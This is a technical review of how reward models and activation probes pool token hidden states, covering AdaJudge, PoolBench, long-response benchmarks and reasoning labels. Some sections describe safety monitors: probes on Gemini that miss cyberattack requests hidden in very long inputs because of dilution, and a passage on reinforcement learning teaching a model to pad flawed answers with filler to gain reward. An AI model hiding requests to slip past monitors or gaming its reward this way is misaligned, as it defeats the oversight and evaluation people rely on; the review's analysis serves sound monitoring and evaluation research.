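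Every score on the hard comparisons is below the 50% that guessing would give, so all of these reward models often preferred an elaborate wrong answer to a plain correct one. With Phi-3.5-mini, AdaJudge was 13.1 points more accurate than last-token pooling on easy comparisons but 13.6 points less accurate on hard ones, which is what a stronger preference for elaborate presentation would produce. These changes nearly cancel, so the overall gain of 1.8 points comes from comparisons between responses in the same style, where accuracy rose by 5.8 points.

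The paper also compares AdaJudge with public reward models. With Qwen3-8B as its base, AdaJudge scored 71.1% on RM-Bench, slightly above the 70.5% of a Skywork model with 27 billion parameters. The gap is weak evidence for AdaJudge's pooling, because the two models also differ in base model and training data. Even with plain last-token pooling, Qwen3-8B beat the Skywork model by 7.4 points on math and trailed it by 14.4 on safety.

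### Does the mean suit safety and the last token math?

*AdaJudge* argues that the mean suits safety, where evidence is spread over the response, and that the last token suits math, which depends on a few tokens such as the final answer. The RM-Bench scores only partly fit this explanation. The last row comes from an ablation in which both readouts had the refinement blocks.

| Base model | Safety, last token | Safety, mean | Math, last token | Math, mean |
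|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 70.8% | 64.4% | 53.1% | 48.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 80.8% | 85.8% | 60.6% | 61.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.9% | 82.6% | 66.6% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-4B with refinement blocks | 84.7% | 77.0% | 65.0% | 68.0% |

On safety, the mean did better with both plain Qwen3 models but worse with Phi-3.5-mini, and it was 7.7 points behind once Qwen3-4B had the refinement blocks. The mean also did much worse in Deng and colleagues' safety results. On math, the last token had a clear lead only with Phi-3.5-mini, where it also led on safety. JudgeBench's 56 math pairs are also inconclusive, with the last token ahead by four pairs with Qwen3-4B and by one with Qwen3-8B, but behind by one with Phi-3.5-mini.

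The paper suggests that mean pooling leads on math in the last row because the refinement blocks spread evidence from a few tokens across the whole sequence. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why mean pooling's safety score fell by 8.8 points at the same time.

The math and code scores of the plain Qwen3-4B baselines may also be swapped. The paper reports 60.6% on math and 67.6% on code for the last token, and 61.0% and 68.0% for the mean. Every other Qwen3 model it tested did better on math than on code, usually with about 65% to 69% on math and 60% to 62% on code. Switching the two scores would make the baselines fit this pattern. AdaJudge's gain over the last token on math would then shrink from 8.3 points to 1.3, and its loss of 6.0 points on code would become a gain of 1.0. The overall scores wouldn't change, and the mean would still score 0.4 points higher than the last token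 on math.

### Pooling or extra layers?

The main comparison changes more than the pooling. AdaJudge has additional transformer layers, three reward heads and a router, and it took 44% to 117% longer to train than the last-token baseline. The mean-pooling baseline averages all non-padding tokens, including the prompt's, while AdaJudge's mean branch averages only the response tokens.

Two ablations on Qwen3-4B help separate the effects of these changes. One keeps the refinement blocks and uses a single readout. The other keeps the three branches and the router but removes the refinement blocks.

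| Readout on Qwen3-4B | Without blocks, RM-Bench / JudgeBench | With blocks, RM-Bench / JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 69.4% / 64.0% | 67.4% / 64.3% |
| Attention | not tested | 69.5% / 65.1% |
| Three branches and router | 69.8% / 62.6% | 70.8% / 66.0% |

Without the blocks, combining all three readouts was barely better than the plain mean on RM-Bench and slightly worse on JudgeBench, so the router alone doesn't explain AdaJudge's lead. The blocks alone don't explain it either, since adding them to the mean lowered its RM-Bench score by two points. The gains appeared when the blocks were combined with attention pooling or with all three readouts.

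The drop in the mean's score is hard to interpret because the version with blocks also leaves out the prompt. Most of the drop came from the hard comparisons, where accuracy fell from 41.4% to 34.8%. The correct response in those comparisons has a plainer style and is usually shorter. A mean that includes the prompt depends on the response's length, so training could use that dependence to offset a preference for long answers, and leaving out the prompt would remove this option. But the mean with Phi-3.5-mini doesn't fit this explanation, because it included the prompt and still did worse than the last token on hard comparisons.

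With blocks, attention pooling alone beat mean pooling by 2.1 points on RM-Bench and by three pairs on JudgeBench. In SWIFT, adding a gate to a plain average also helped. A natural next test is attention pooling without the blocks, which would show whether a much simpler reward model could match AdaJudge.

### Sampling error

JudgeBench is small enough that a few pairs can change the ranking. The paper gives only percentages for the benchmark's four parts, but they are enough to work out how many pairs each part contains. The coding scores are all multiples of 1/42, so 61.9% is 26 of 42 pairs and 81.0% is 34 of 42. The other scores fit 154 pairs on knowledge, 98 on reasoning and 56 on math, which together with the 42 coding pairs make the stated total of 350.

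For a reward model that is right on a proportion p of n pairs, the standard error is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

The standard error for 64% accuracy on 350 pairs is 2.6 percentage points. For 76% accuracy on 42 coding pairs it is 6.6 points, so a 95% interval extends about 13 points in each direction.

The largest gap between the mean and the last token on any part of JudgeBench was 19 points, or eight pairs, on coding with Qwen3-4B. The mean led by two coding pairs with Qwen3-8B and trailed by two with Phi-3.5-mini. With Qwen3-8B, the mean also got ten more reasoning pairs right than the last token, but ten fewer knowledge pairs.

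These standard errors overstate the uncertainty about the difference between two readouts, because both are tested on the same pairs. That uncertainty depends on how many pairs they disagree on. AdaJudge was right on seven more pairs than mean pooling with Qwen3-4B, nine more with Qwen3-8B and 13 more with Phi-3.5-mini. A lead of seven is statistically significant at the 5% level only if the two models disagree on at most about a dozen of the 350 pairs, and separately trained reward models with accuracies near 65% almost certainly disagree on more. A lead of 13 would be significant with up to about 44 disagreements.

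RM-Bench has more prompts, and the standard error of an overall score is at most about 1.3 points if its four subject areas are similar in size. AdaJudge's lead over the better baseline was 1.8 points with Phi-3.5-mini, 1.4 with Qwen3-4B and 3.8 with Qwen3-8B. Only the Qwen3-8B lead is well above the sampling error.

None of this accounts for variation between training runs, because the paper reports no repeated runs with different seeds. The patent experiments show that such variation can be larger than the effect of pooling. Still, AdaJudge led in all six overall comparisons, which would be surprising if the design had no benefit. This is reasonably good evidence that the whole design helps, but support for any one pooling rule is weak.

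### The router's small weight on the last token

*AdaJudge* also plots the router's average weights in the Qwen3-4B version. The attention branch gets more weight on math and code, the mean branch gets more on safety, and the last-token branch gets little on any subject. The paper concludes that the last token is generally not enough by itself and that attention pooling largely takes its place.

The safety results show that the router's weights are a poor guide to which readout works best. The router gave the mean more weight for safety, but in the ablation with blocks, the mean alone scored 77.0% on safety. The last token alone scored 84.7%, slightly above the full AdaJudge's 84.5%.

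A branch with a small weight can also make a large contribution, because each branch has its own reward head and its scores can have any scale. Suppose the last-token branch has a weight of 0.1 and scores the better response 10 points higher, while the mean branch has a weight of 0.6 and scores it 1 point higher. The last-token branch then adds 1.0 to the margin and the mean branch adds 0.6.

The attention branch can also rely on the last token. Its softmax covers every position, so it could put most of its weight on the end of the response, as SWIFT's gate did in several examples. Evidence from the last token would then be counted as the attention branch's contribution to the reward. Plotting the attention branch's weights by position would show whether this happens.

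The training penalty also allows the router to ignore one branch. It applies only when the entropy of the weights, which measures how evenly they are spread, falls below 0.7. An equal split between two branches, with no weight on the third, has an entropy of 0.693, so the penalty is almost zero.

The router's weights depend on more than the type of task. It takes the response's vectors as input as well as the prompt's, so two responses to the same prompt can get different weights. If both had branch scores of 2, 0 and 0, and the router gave the first branch a weight of 0.9 for one response and 0.1 for the other, their rewards would be 1.8 and 0.2. The router can therefore score quality itself, and its average weights reflect this as well as the choice of readout.

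The refinement blocks may be another reason for the small weight. The researchers measured how closely the difference between a preferred and a rejected response's vectors matched the direction that raises the reward. The blocks improved this match for the mean and attention branches but left it unchanged or made it worse for the last token. This suggests that the blocks made evidence easier to read at other positions. A standard reward model reads only the last token, so training can teach it to gather the evidence there.

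### PoolBench

*POOLBENCH* (Agarwal, 2026) compares many more pooling rules, 19 in all, though not for rewards. It uses linear probes on frozen models to detect 17 properties of a text, such as academic tone, politeness, toxicity and hedging. The models are Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, and most of the 37,693 passages are 300 to 500 tokens long. The score is AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random passage with the property above a random passage without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

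| Pooling | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Hierarchical mean | 0.780 |
| Weighted by the model's own attention | 0.770 |
| Mean | 0.770 |
| Mean of the last 16 tokens | 0.766 |
| One random token | 0.765 |
| Last token | 0.764 |
| Maximum | 0.748 |
| First token | 0.502 |

A single random token did about as well as the last one, so for most of these properties the evidence must be present at many positions. The mean's lead over the last token was only 0.006. Its average rank was better, 6.97 against 13.12, but the difference of 6.15 is below the 8.07 needed to pass Agarwal's statistical test. The order also varied by model, with the last token ahead of the mean by about 0.010 on Llama but behind by 0.011 on Gemma and 0.017 on Mistral. For each model, Agarwal used the layer where the mean worked best, which slightly favors the mean, although the rankings were similar at other layers.

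The winning rule's lead is hard to explain because the rule is nearly the same as the plain mean. It divides a passage into four equal parts, averages each part, and averages the four results. For a passage whose length is divisible by four, this is exactly the plain mean. For 301 tokens, the parts have 76, 76, 76 and 73 tokens, and no token's weight differs from the plain mean's by more than about 3%. The rule's AUROC is 0.010 higher than the mean's, which is more than the mean's lead over the last token. The passages for two properties, toxicity and politeness, are shorter, so the weights can differ more, but AUROC would have to rise by about 0.08 on each to explain the whole difference. The code may also compute something other than the published formula, since two other rules have identical formulas, both taking the first token, but one scored 0.50 and the other 0.66.

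If the hierarchical rule does behave like a mean, the best evidence for averaging comes from six properties of medium difficulty, including toxicity, politeness, frustration and sentiment. On these, the rule beat the last token for every property and model, by 0.042 to 0.113, and these gains account for almost all of its overall lead of 0.016. But how the probe's direction was calculated mattered far more than pooling; the best and worst methods differed by 0.147.

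PoolBench is least informative about small differences between otherwise similar texts, which are the closest match to a single error in a response. For hedging, causation, contrast and some other properties, it pairs each passage with a copy in which only the relevant words have changed. Four of these properties had average AUROCs between 0.39 and 0.41, which Agarwal describes as near chance and attributes to the limits of the models' hidden states. But scores that far below 0.5 suggest that some pairs may have been split between the training and test data. If a passage is in the test data and its copy, which has the opposite label, is in the training data, the probe can learn to associate their shared content with the wrong label. Keeping each pair together would prevent this and give a fairer test of whether any readout can find a few decisive words.

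## Long responses

An error changes an average less in a longer response, but among the direct comparisons of readouts in reward models, those that reported a length limit used fairly short text. Cheng and colleagues allowed 512 tokens, including the prompt, and cut longer inputs from the left to preserve the replies. Guo and colleagues used solutions of up to 1,024 tokens for SWIFT, and the training sequences in *AdaJudge* had at most 4,096. Outside reward modeling, most of PoolBench's passages had 300 to 500 tokens, and Ennadir and colleagues varied the length only up to 128 tokens. As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to compare readouts in reward models on longer responses.

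Real responses can be much longer. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) includes correct math solutions that average about 6,200 tokens, the longest of which has more than 36,000. Its experiments vary response length but not the readout. Several probe experiments vary the readout, some on very long text, but they detect harmful or risky content instead of scoring responses for preference.

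### One error in up to 8,000 tokens

Huang, He and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 write responses to 100 prompts at eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They inserted a false statement or a harmful passage into one copy of each response, and a similar but correct or harmless passage at the same place in another copy. A good reward model should prefer the second copy. They made 7,200 pairs in total, which fits a design with one error per pair and one position for every thousand tokens. That design gives 36 combinations of length and position for each prompt and kind of error.

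One study compared Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model, which reads the last token, with GPT-4o, which writes out its verdict. GPT-4o became less accurate as the responses grew longer, and it missed more errors in the middle of a response than at either end. Skywork's accuracy depended much less on length, but it was higher when the error came near the end.

The weak effect of length is encouraging for the last-token readout. The effect of position supports the worry that this readout neglects early text. It is better evidence than the masking tests by Zang and by Dou and colleagues, because here the early text differs between the two responses. Huang, He and colleagues attribute the position effect to the training data. The two sequences in a preference pair share a prompt and differ only after it, so a reward model may learn to concentrate on the later part of its input.

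The readout itself could also be responsible. Scoring the same pairs with a mean-pooled reward model would help separate the two explanations. More tokens follow an early error than a late one, so an early error can lower the scores of more tokens. If the readout is responsible, mean pooling should therefore do better on early errors than on late ones.

In another experiment, they split 30,000 training pairs into four groups by length and trained reward models on each group. The scalar models' accuracy on the benchmark hardly changed with the length of the training responses. A reward model trained on short responses may therefore work on longer ones, at least up to several thousand tokens. *LongRM* (2025), another benchmark for long text, doesn't test this, because it lengthens the material that accompanies the question and studies reward models that explain their choices in writing.

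### Probes on inputs of up to a million tokens

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence of how readouts behave on inputs far longer than any in training. The researchers trained probes on hidden states from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The short attacks had fewer than 10,000 tokens. The ordinary long inputs were mostly computer code and averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The long attacks hid a harmful request in similar material, at the start, at the end or just before the last block of code.

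Besides the plain mean, the results below cover four readouts:

- The moving average starts from a probe trained with the mean. At each token, it adds half of that token's score to half of the previous average, so the latest four tokens have about 94% of the weight. The final score is the highest value that this average reaches.
- Attention computes a softmax-weighted average for each of several heads and adds the results.
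- The maximum per head, which Kramár and colleagues call MultiMax, takes the highest token score for each head and adds those.
- The maximum of rolling means takes an attention-weighted average within every window of 10 consecutive tokens and keeps the highest.

The table gives error rates for probes trained without long inputs, except in the last row.

| Readout | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long inputs flagged |
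|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Maximum per head | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Maximum of rolling means | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, trained on long inputs too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The mean and attention probes were about as good as the others on short attacks but missed nearly all the long ones. The percentages are consistent with the mean probe catching two of 231 long attacks. Dilution explains both failures. A 100-token request makes up about 0.01% of a 900,000-token input, and a softmax trained on short inputs doesn't learn logits large enough to compensate. Kramár and colleagues write that attention raises too many false alarms on long inputs, but in their results the attention probe raised none and missed most of the attacks.

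The first two rows best isolate the effect of the readout, because they use the same kind of trained linear probe and differ only in how they combine token scores. Switching from the mean to the moving average cut the share of long attacks missed from 99.1% to 1.7%, but raised the false alarm rate from 0.5% to 13.6%. The other probes also pass each hidden state through a small network first, so they differ from the linear ones in more than pooling.

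A maximum avoids dilution because extra tokens can't lower it, but each extra token is another chance of a false alarm. Suppose an ordinary token has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, independently of the others. An input of 1,000 tokens would then raise a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens would do so 59% of the time. Rolling means reduce this risk because a single stray token can't raise the average of a window by much.

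The pooling used in training also matters. When Kramár and colleagues switched a probe trained with attention to a maximum per head, it caught every long attack but flagged 44.0% of ordinary long inputs. Training with the maximum reduced false alarms to 7.8%, but that result was fragile, since a version with 20 heads flagged 82.1%.

The last row shows that attention can work on very long inputs if it is trained on them. Training on them was 22 times as expensive because their hidden states didn't fit in the processors' memory. The rolling-means probe had similar error rates on long inputs without that expense.

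### Probes on conversations and completions

Maximum readouts worked less well when the relevant evidence was spread more widely. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on a frozen Llama-3.3-70B to recognize conversations in which a bad answer could cause serious harm. They trained on synthetic conversations and tested on six other datasets, including medical dialogues and requests for mental health support.

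Of the six readouts compared, attention, the mean and a "softmax" readout did best, with only small differences among them. The softmax readout weights each token by its own score, so it doesn't learn a separate query. The last token did poorly throughout. The maximum and the maximum of rolling means over 40-token windows were generally weaker than the best three but nearly matched them on one set of medical dialogues.

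McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the stakes of a conversation often depend on all of its tokens, and that only the best three readouts take every token into account. The last token can also attend to the whole conversation, so the second claim isn't quite right, but nothing had trained this frozen model to summarize the stakes at that token. The mean's good results are consistent with its failure on Gemini's long inputs, where the relevant request was a tiny part of the text.

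In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) compared attention pooling with mean pooling on completions of different lengths. Their probes predict whether a safety classifier will label a model's completion unsafe. To make one probe work on several language models, they replaced each token's hidden state with its angular distances from the hidden states of 600 reference examples.

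With these features, attention pooling did worse than mean pooling overall. On BeaverTails, it came close on short completions but fell well behind on long ones. Giving the rarer unsafe examples more influence in training and penalizing large weights more strongly narrowed the gap but didn't close it. On Toxic-chat, the other dataset, the largest remaining gap was on medium-length completions.

Dilution could explain the BeaverTails pattern but not the Toxic-chat results. Attention also did about as well as the mean when Bakker and Louizos used ordinary hidden states, so the problem comes from combining attention with these particular features. They had only 600 training examples per dataset, mostly safe ones, which may be too few to learn both what unsafe text looks like and which tokens to weight. The result is a reason to compare learned attention with a plain mean, but it is weak evidence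 that attention works badly on long responses.

### Differences between detection and preference

Detecting harm is simpler than judging quality. One harmful request makes an input an attack, however harmless the rest is, so taking the maximum token score suits this task. A high score means harm for these probes but quality for a reward model, so the reward model's counterpart to the maximum is the lowest token score. But a preference between two essays depends on their strengths as well as their faults, and the lowest score alone would ignore the strengths.

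The probes for Gemini also compare each score with a fixed threshold, which Kramár and colleagues chose on short inputs. Dilution can lower a long attack's score below that threshold. A reward model instead compares responses to the same prompt, so even a diluted error can change which one ranks higher. Mean pooling may therefore fail less completely in a reward model than it did on Gemini's long inputs.

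All these probe experiments used frozen language models, whereas training a reward model usually updates the whole model. The Gemini inputs were more than 100 times as long as the longest responses in the planted-error test. The Gemini results are good evidence about how pooling rules behave at extreme lengths, but they don't show which rule would best rank two 5,000-token answers.

### Does the readout cause length bias?

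Length bias is a reward model's tendency to score longer responses higher whether or not they are more helpful. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures length in characters and treats length bias as one of several biases toward superficial features, including exclamation marks and many paragraphs.

Much of the length bias comes from the training data. As *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) explains, the responses that annotators choose tend to be longer than those they reject, so length helps a reward model predict their choices. Some tests also give an advantage to reward models that score longer text higher. In all five categories of Long-form RewardBench, the better responses are longer on average, by 5% for math and by 55% for answers based on retrieved documents.

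Some preference for length is also justified, because a detailed answer can be more useful. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, two methods for reducing length bias lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favored the longer response.

The readout can add or remove a length bias. Summing token scores favors long responses, and so does taking the highest score, because extra tokens can raise the maximum but never lower it. Taking the lowest score favors short responses. A masked mean has no built-in length preference when every token scores the same.

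With mean pooling, the reward can still increase with length, because hidden states can contain information about position. Suppose training gives token number t a score of t/1,000. The mean score is then about 0.05 for a 100-token response and 0.25 for a 500-token response, while the last-token scores are 0.1 and 0.5. Both readouts give the longer response a higher reward because the token scores increase with position.

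In best-of-N sampling, random noise can make mean pooling favor short responses. A mean over fewer tokens is noisier, so the highest score is more likely to belong to a short response. Suppose eight candidates have 20 tokens, eight have 200, and all are equally good. If each token's score has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring short candidate scores about 0.32 too high on average, and the highest-scoring long one about 0.10 too high.

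The experiments suggest that changing the readout alters the length bias but doesn't remove it. In the hard comparisons of RM-Bench, where the correct response is plainer and usually shorter, the last-token and mean baselines in *AdaJudge* all did worse than guessing. Which of the two did better depended on the base model. A length bias could also explain the mean's poor results in the safety experiment by Deng and colleagues, but they didn't test this.

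Training can also reverse the bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds that some reward models trained to avoid length bias now overcorrect for it. Reward models usually use the last-token readout. Since the bias can go in either direction with that readout, it probably depends more on the training than on the readout.

### Adding filler to a flawed response

A readout can reward length even when the extra words add nothing. The flawed response in the running example has 20 tokens. The wrong token scores −10 and the other 19 score +1 each, so the total is 9 and the mean is 0.45. Adding 180 ordinary tokens that also score +1 each raises the total to 189 and the mean to 0.945. The error is still there, but the response now scores almost as well as a flawless one, which gets 1 at either length.

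The table applies other readouts to the same token scores. Its values are calculated from the definitions, not measured in experiments. The attention row assumes the wrong token's logit is 5 higher than the others.

| Readout | 20 tokens | With 180 tokens of filler |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.45 | 0.945 |
| Attention | −8.75 | −3.70 |
| Highest token score | 1 | 1 |
| Lowest token score | −10 | −10 |
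| Lowest average over 10 consecutive tokens | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The highest token score is unaffected by the error. The lowest token score and the lowest window average both keep the full penalty no matter how much filler follows. Attention pooling still scores the flawed response much lower than the flawless one, but filler recovers about half of the lost reward.

With a last-token readout, adding filler after an error can raise the reward, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on what the final hidden state contains. If attention carries information about the error to the last token as well as it did without the filler, the reward doesn't change. If that information weakens with distance, the reward rises, and the results on planted errors suggest this may happen. The reward could also fall if training has taught the model to recognize filler.

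With mean pooling, reinforcement learning could teach a language model to gain reward by writing more ordinary sentences instead of correcting its mistakes. Adding text raises the mean whenever the new tokens score higher on average than the existing ones, so padding helps poor responses the most. For example, filler that scores 0.6 would raise the average of a response at 0.45 but lower that of a response at 0.9.

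Using the lowest token score would remove this incentive, but good responses would lose reward simply for being long. If every token of a flawless response scores 1 plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the lowest score averages about −0.9 for 20 tokens, −1.7 for 200 and −2.4 for 2,000. Averaging over short windows reduces this noise, but it then takes a longer run of bad tokens to produce a very low score.

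*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) measures dilution using pairs of texts whose hidden states differ only at the last token. On 5,030 pairs of short statements, the difference between the two averaged vectors pointed in almost exactly the same direction as the difference between the two last-token vectors, but was smaller by a factor equal to the number of tokens. This factor was typically 17 to 20 for these statements and about 195 for film reviews.

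Mean pooling's division by length can affect a probe's decisions because it shrinks the difference more for long texts than for short ones. One probe labeled 66% of the statements true with mean pooling and 55% without the division.

### How early the evidence appears

Preference labels may depend heavily on how a response begins. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) cut the ends off both responses in each training pair and trained a 2-billion-parameter reward model on what remained. They tested it on RewardBench, a general set of response pairs. The table gives overall accuracy for four training sets.

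| Training data | Whole responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 70.0% | 69.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9% | 73.3% | 71.9% | 70.2% | 63.6% |
| RLHFlow | 66.0% | 72.2% | 69.7% | 62.4% | 55.6% |
| SHP | 70.1% | 70.6% | 69.9% | 68.8% | 67.1% |

Removing half of every response lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 points. This held on SHP, whose responses were written by people, so the pattern isn't limited to text from language models. In a separate test on UltraFeedback, average accuracy was 88% with whole responses, 88.3% with the first half and 70.5% with the first tenth. With the first tenth, the reward model kept just over half of its advantage over guessing.

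Accuracy changed much more in some individual categories than it did overall. With the Skywork data, cutting responses in half lowered accuracy on chat from 80.7% to 73.2%, and keeping only a third lowered it to 58.7%. With the RLHFlow data, accuracy on reasoning rose from 59.8% to 83.7% when responses were cut in half. Qi and colleagues suggest that truncation removes noise, but with a gain as large as 24 points, differences between training runs may also have contributed.

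If a chosen response is twice as long as the rejected one, it is still twice as long after both are cut to their first 40%, so a reward model trained on the truncated pairs could still use length as another clue to which response annotators preferred. Cutting both responses to the same number of tokens would remove that clue and better measure how much evidence the opening text contains.

Despite this doubt, the results suggest that for a last-token readout, the last token's hidden state often has to carry useful evidence from the start of a long response. But if later text repeats that evidence, as it may, a readout that concentrates on the end loses little.

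The training labels may be the larger problem. If the opening usually predicts which response annotators chose, the Bradley–Terry loss does little to train a reward model to detect a mistake thousands of tokens later, whichever pooling method it uses. Giving late tokens more weight wouldn't help much if the head had never learned to score such mistakes low. Qi and colleagues themselves warn that training on truncated responses may improve benchmark scores while moving models further from what people value.

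## Responses that depend on reasoning

In reasoning tasks, a solution can reach the right final answer through a wrong argument, so the choice of training labels matters as well as how the reward model pools its hidden states. An outcome reward model is trained on labels that show only whether the final answer is right, while a process reward model is trained on labels that show whether each step is sound.

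A small algebra problem from Nikulkov shows how answer and argument can come apart. The sum of x and y is 3, x is greater than y by 1, and the task is to find x. A correct solution gets to 2y = 2, then y = 1 and x = 2. Other solutions might go wrong in three ways:

- One derives y = 1 and x = 2 correctly but concludes that x = 3.
- One goes from 2y = 2 to y = 2, then gives 2 as the value of x. The answer is right by luck.
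- One also writes y = 2, notices that 2y would then be 4, and corrects itself to y = 1 and x = 2.

Solutions to hard problems often reach the right final answer despite an error in the reasoning. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics mark the earliest error in 3,400 solutions written by open models. Half of the solutions for each set of problems had a right final answer. The last column below is calculated from their counts and this even split.

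| Problems | Right answers that contain a flawed step | Flawed solutions that reach a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 3.5% | 3.4% |
| MATH (competition) | 18.8% | 15.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Omni-MATH (Olympiad) | 51.8% | 34.1% |

The annotators could not agree on about 30% of the solutions they saw. Zheng and colleagues discarded those solutions, so the true rates may differ.

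### Sound steps and a wrong answer

Both kinds of label penalize the solution that concludes x = 3. Step labels mark only the conclusion as wrong, but an outcome label applies to the whole solution, so with mean pooling it also lowers the scores of the correct steps.

The last-token readout is well placed to detect this error because the wrong answer is only a few tokens before the position it reads. The hidden state at that position must still reflect that the conclusion contradicts the line before it. Mean pooling gives the conclusion little weight. If the conclusion takes up five of 200 tokens, and each of those scores −10 instead of +1, the solution's reward is only 55/200, or about 0.28, lower than a flawless solution's. Attention pooling can learn to concentrate its weight on the stated answer, as SWIFT's gate did on mathematics problems.

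### A right answer from a flawed step

A solution that reaches the right answer through flawed steps gets the same outcome label as a flawless one, so training on these labels doesn't directly teach a readout to score it lower. A readout can learn to penalize flaws only because flawed steps usually lead to wrong answers. On GSM8K, only 3.4% of the flawed solutions had the right answer, so for a reward model that can't check the answer itself, a flaw is strong evidence that the answer is wrong. On Omni-MATH, a third of the flawed solutions had the right answer, so a flaw is weaker evidence.

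*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) includes an example of such a penalty. Its verifiers are reward models trained only on outcome labels to predict whether a solution's final answer is right. One verifier gave a low score to a solution with a right answer but a faulty explanation. The score was wrong according to the outcome label, but someone grading the reasoning would agree with it. The example is one of five hand-picked ones, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

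A better reward model might stop making this useful mistake. If it can verify the final answer, the flaw in the reasoning no longer helps it predict the outcome label, so training no longer keeps the score low. This applies to all three readouts.

Step labels mark the move from 2y = 2 to y = 2 as wrong, whatever follows it. A last-token readout can use these labels if the developer combines them into one label for whether every step is correct. The readout then depends on the model's attention layers to carry information about the error to the last token. Mean pooling dilutes the wrong step among the correct ones. Attention pooling can largely avoid this if it learns to weight the wrong step heavily.

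### An error that the solution corrects

When a solution contains a mistake that is later corrected, its outcome label is "correct". If each step is labeled separately, the mistaken step stays labeled as wrong, but a label for all the reasoning so far can change back to "correct" after the correction.

When a response makes an error and later corrects it, the last token can attend to both, so a last-token readout can learn that the error no longer matters. Mean pooling still includes the error's hidden states, which the later correction can't change because of the causal mask, so later tokens would have to score higher to compensate. Attention pooling also reads these unchanged states, but it can learn to put more weight on the correction than on the error.

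In practice, a reward read from the last token may still reflect an error that the model has already corrected. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained two probes on frozen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using labels from Claude. One probe judges whether the current step contains an error, and the other judges whether the reasoning so far is still affected by one. In an example where the model corrected itself, the first probe reacted at once, but the second returned to a low error score only after several sound steps. A reward model that recovered as slowly would penalize a response whose error was corrected just before the end. However, the evidence for slow recovery is mainly a few plotted examples.

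Lu and colleagues also used the second probe, at the last step, to predict whether the final answer was wrong. On Llama-3.1-8B it had an AUROC of 0.727, compared with 0.611 for a probe that averaged the hidden states of all tokens up to that point. The gap was only 0.024 on a Qwen model and 0.008 on a DeepSeek one. The better probe pooled only the current step, which should help when earlier errors no longer matter. But it also received the first probe's score and had an extra term in its loss, so the gap can't be attributed to pooling alone.

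### Training a score at every token

A reward model can also be trained to give a useful score at every token instead of only at the end. Cobbe and colleagues compared the two approaches on GSM8K. One verifier made a single prediction after the whole solution, while the other predicted after every solution token whether the final answer would be correct.

The token-level verifier learned more slowly but ended up more accurate, while the single-prediction verifier soon began to overfit. The researchers suggest that predicting at every token encourages the model to judge the reasoning throughout instead of memorizing final answers. But the single-prediction verifier reached about the same accuracy once they added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, so the extra predictions may have helped mostly by preventing overfitting.

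This approach needs a label for each response, and preference data only says which of two responses is better. Nikulkov gets around this by using the reward model's own final score as the target for its earlier scores. The method, temporally coherent reward modeling, adds two terms to the Bradley–Terry loss. If r_k is the score at token k and r_K is the score at the last token, the terms for one response are

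lookahead = (r_0 − r_K)² + (r_1 − r_K)² + … + (r_{K−1} − r_K)²

smoothness = (r_0 − r_1)² + (r_1 − r_2)² + … + (r_{K−1} − r_K)²

Training treats the later score in each squared difference as fixed and adjusts only the earlier one. Otherwise the model could reduce the loss by making its final score less informative.

The lookahead term makes each score a prediction of the final reward. If responses with a certain beginning receive a reward of 3 half the time and −1 the other half, the score with the smallest average squared error is the expected reward, 1. The smoothness term makes each score predict the next, which leads to the same result one token at a time. It also discourages jumps at tokens that add no information. Reinforcement learning uses the same two kinds of target, known as Monte Carlo and temporal-difference targets, to train value functions, which predict future reward.

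The full loss adds 0.1 times the smoothness term and 0.01 times the lookahead term for both responses in a pair. The architecture and the training data stay the same. Nikulkov trained on about 90% of a Skywork preference dataset and tested on the rest, reading the score either at the last token or halfway through each response.

| Base model | Halfway, standard loss | Halfway, new loss | Last token, standard loss | Last token, new loss |
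|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 48.0% | 63.5% | 83.9% | 84.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 52.3% | 57.6% | 86.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.4% | 78.1% | 90.3% | 89.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.0% | 74.3% | 90.3% | 90.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.1% | 88.7% | 93.2% | 93.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 60.1% | 88.9% | 93.5% | 93.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.1% | 84.7% | 92.6% | 92.5% |

With the standard loss, accuracy halfway through a response was between 48% and 60%, close to guessing. The new loss raised it to as much as 88.9% and changed the final accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points. The first halves of two responses are therefore often enough to predict which one people will prefer, as Qi and colleagues also found when they trained on truncated responses. The gain was smaller on other data, such as HH-RLHF, where halfway accuracy with Llama rose from 53.3% to 66.1%.

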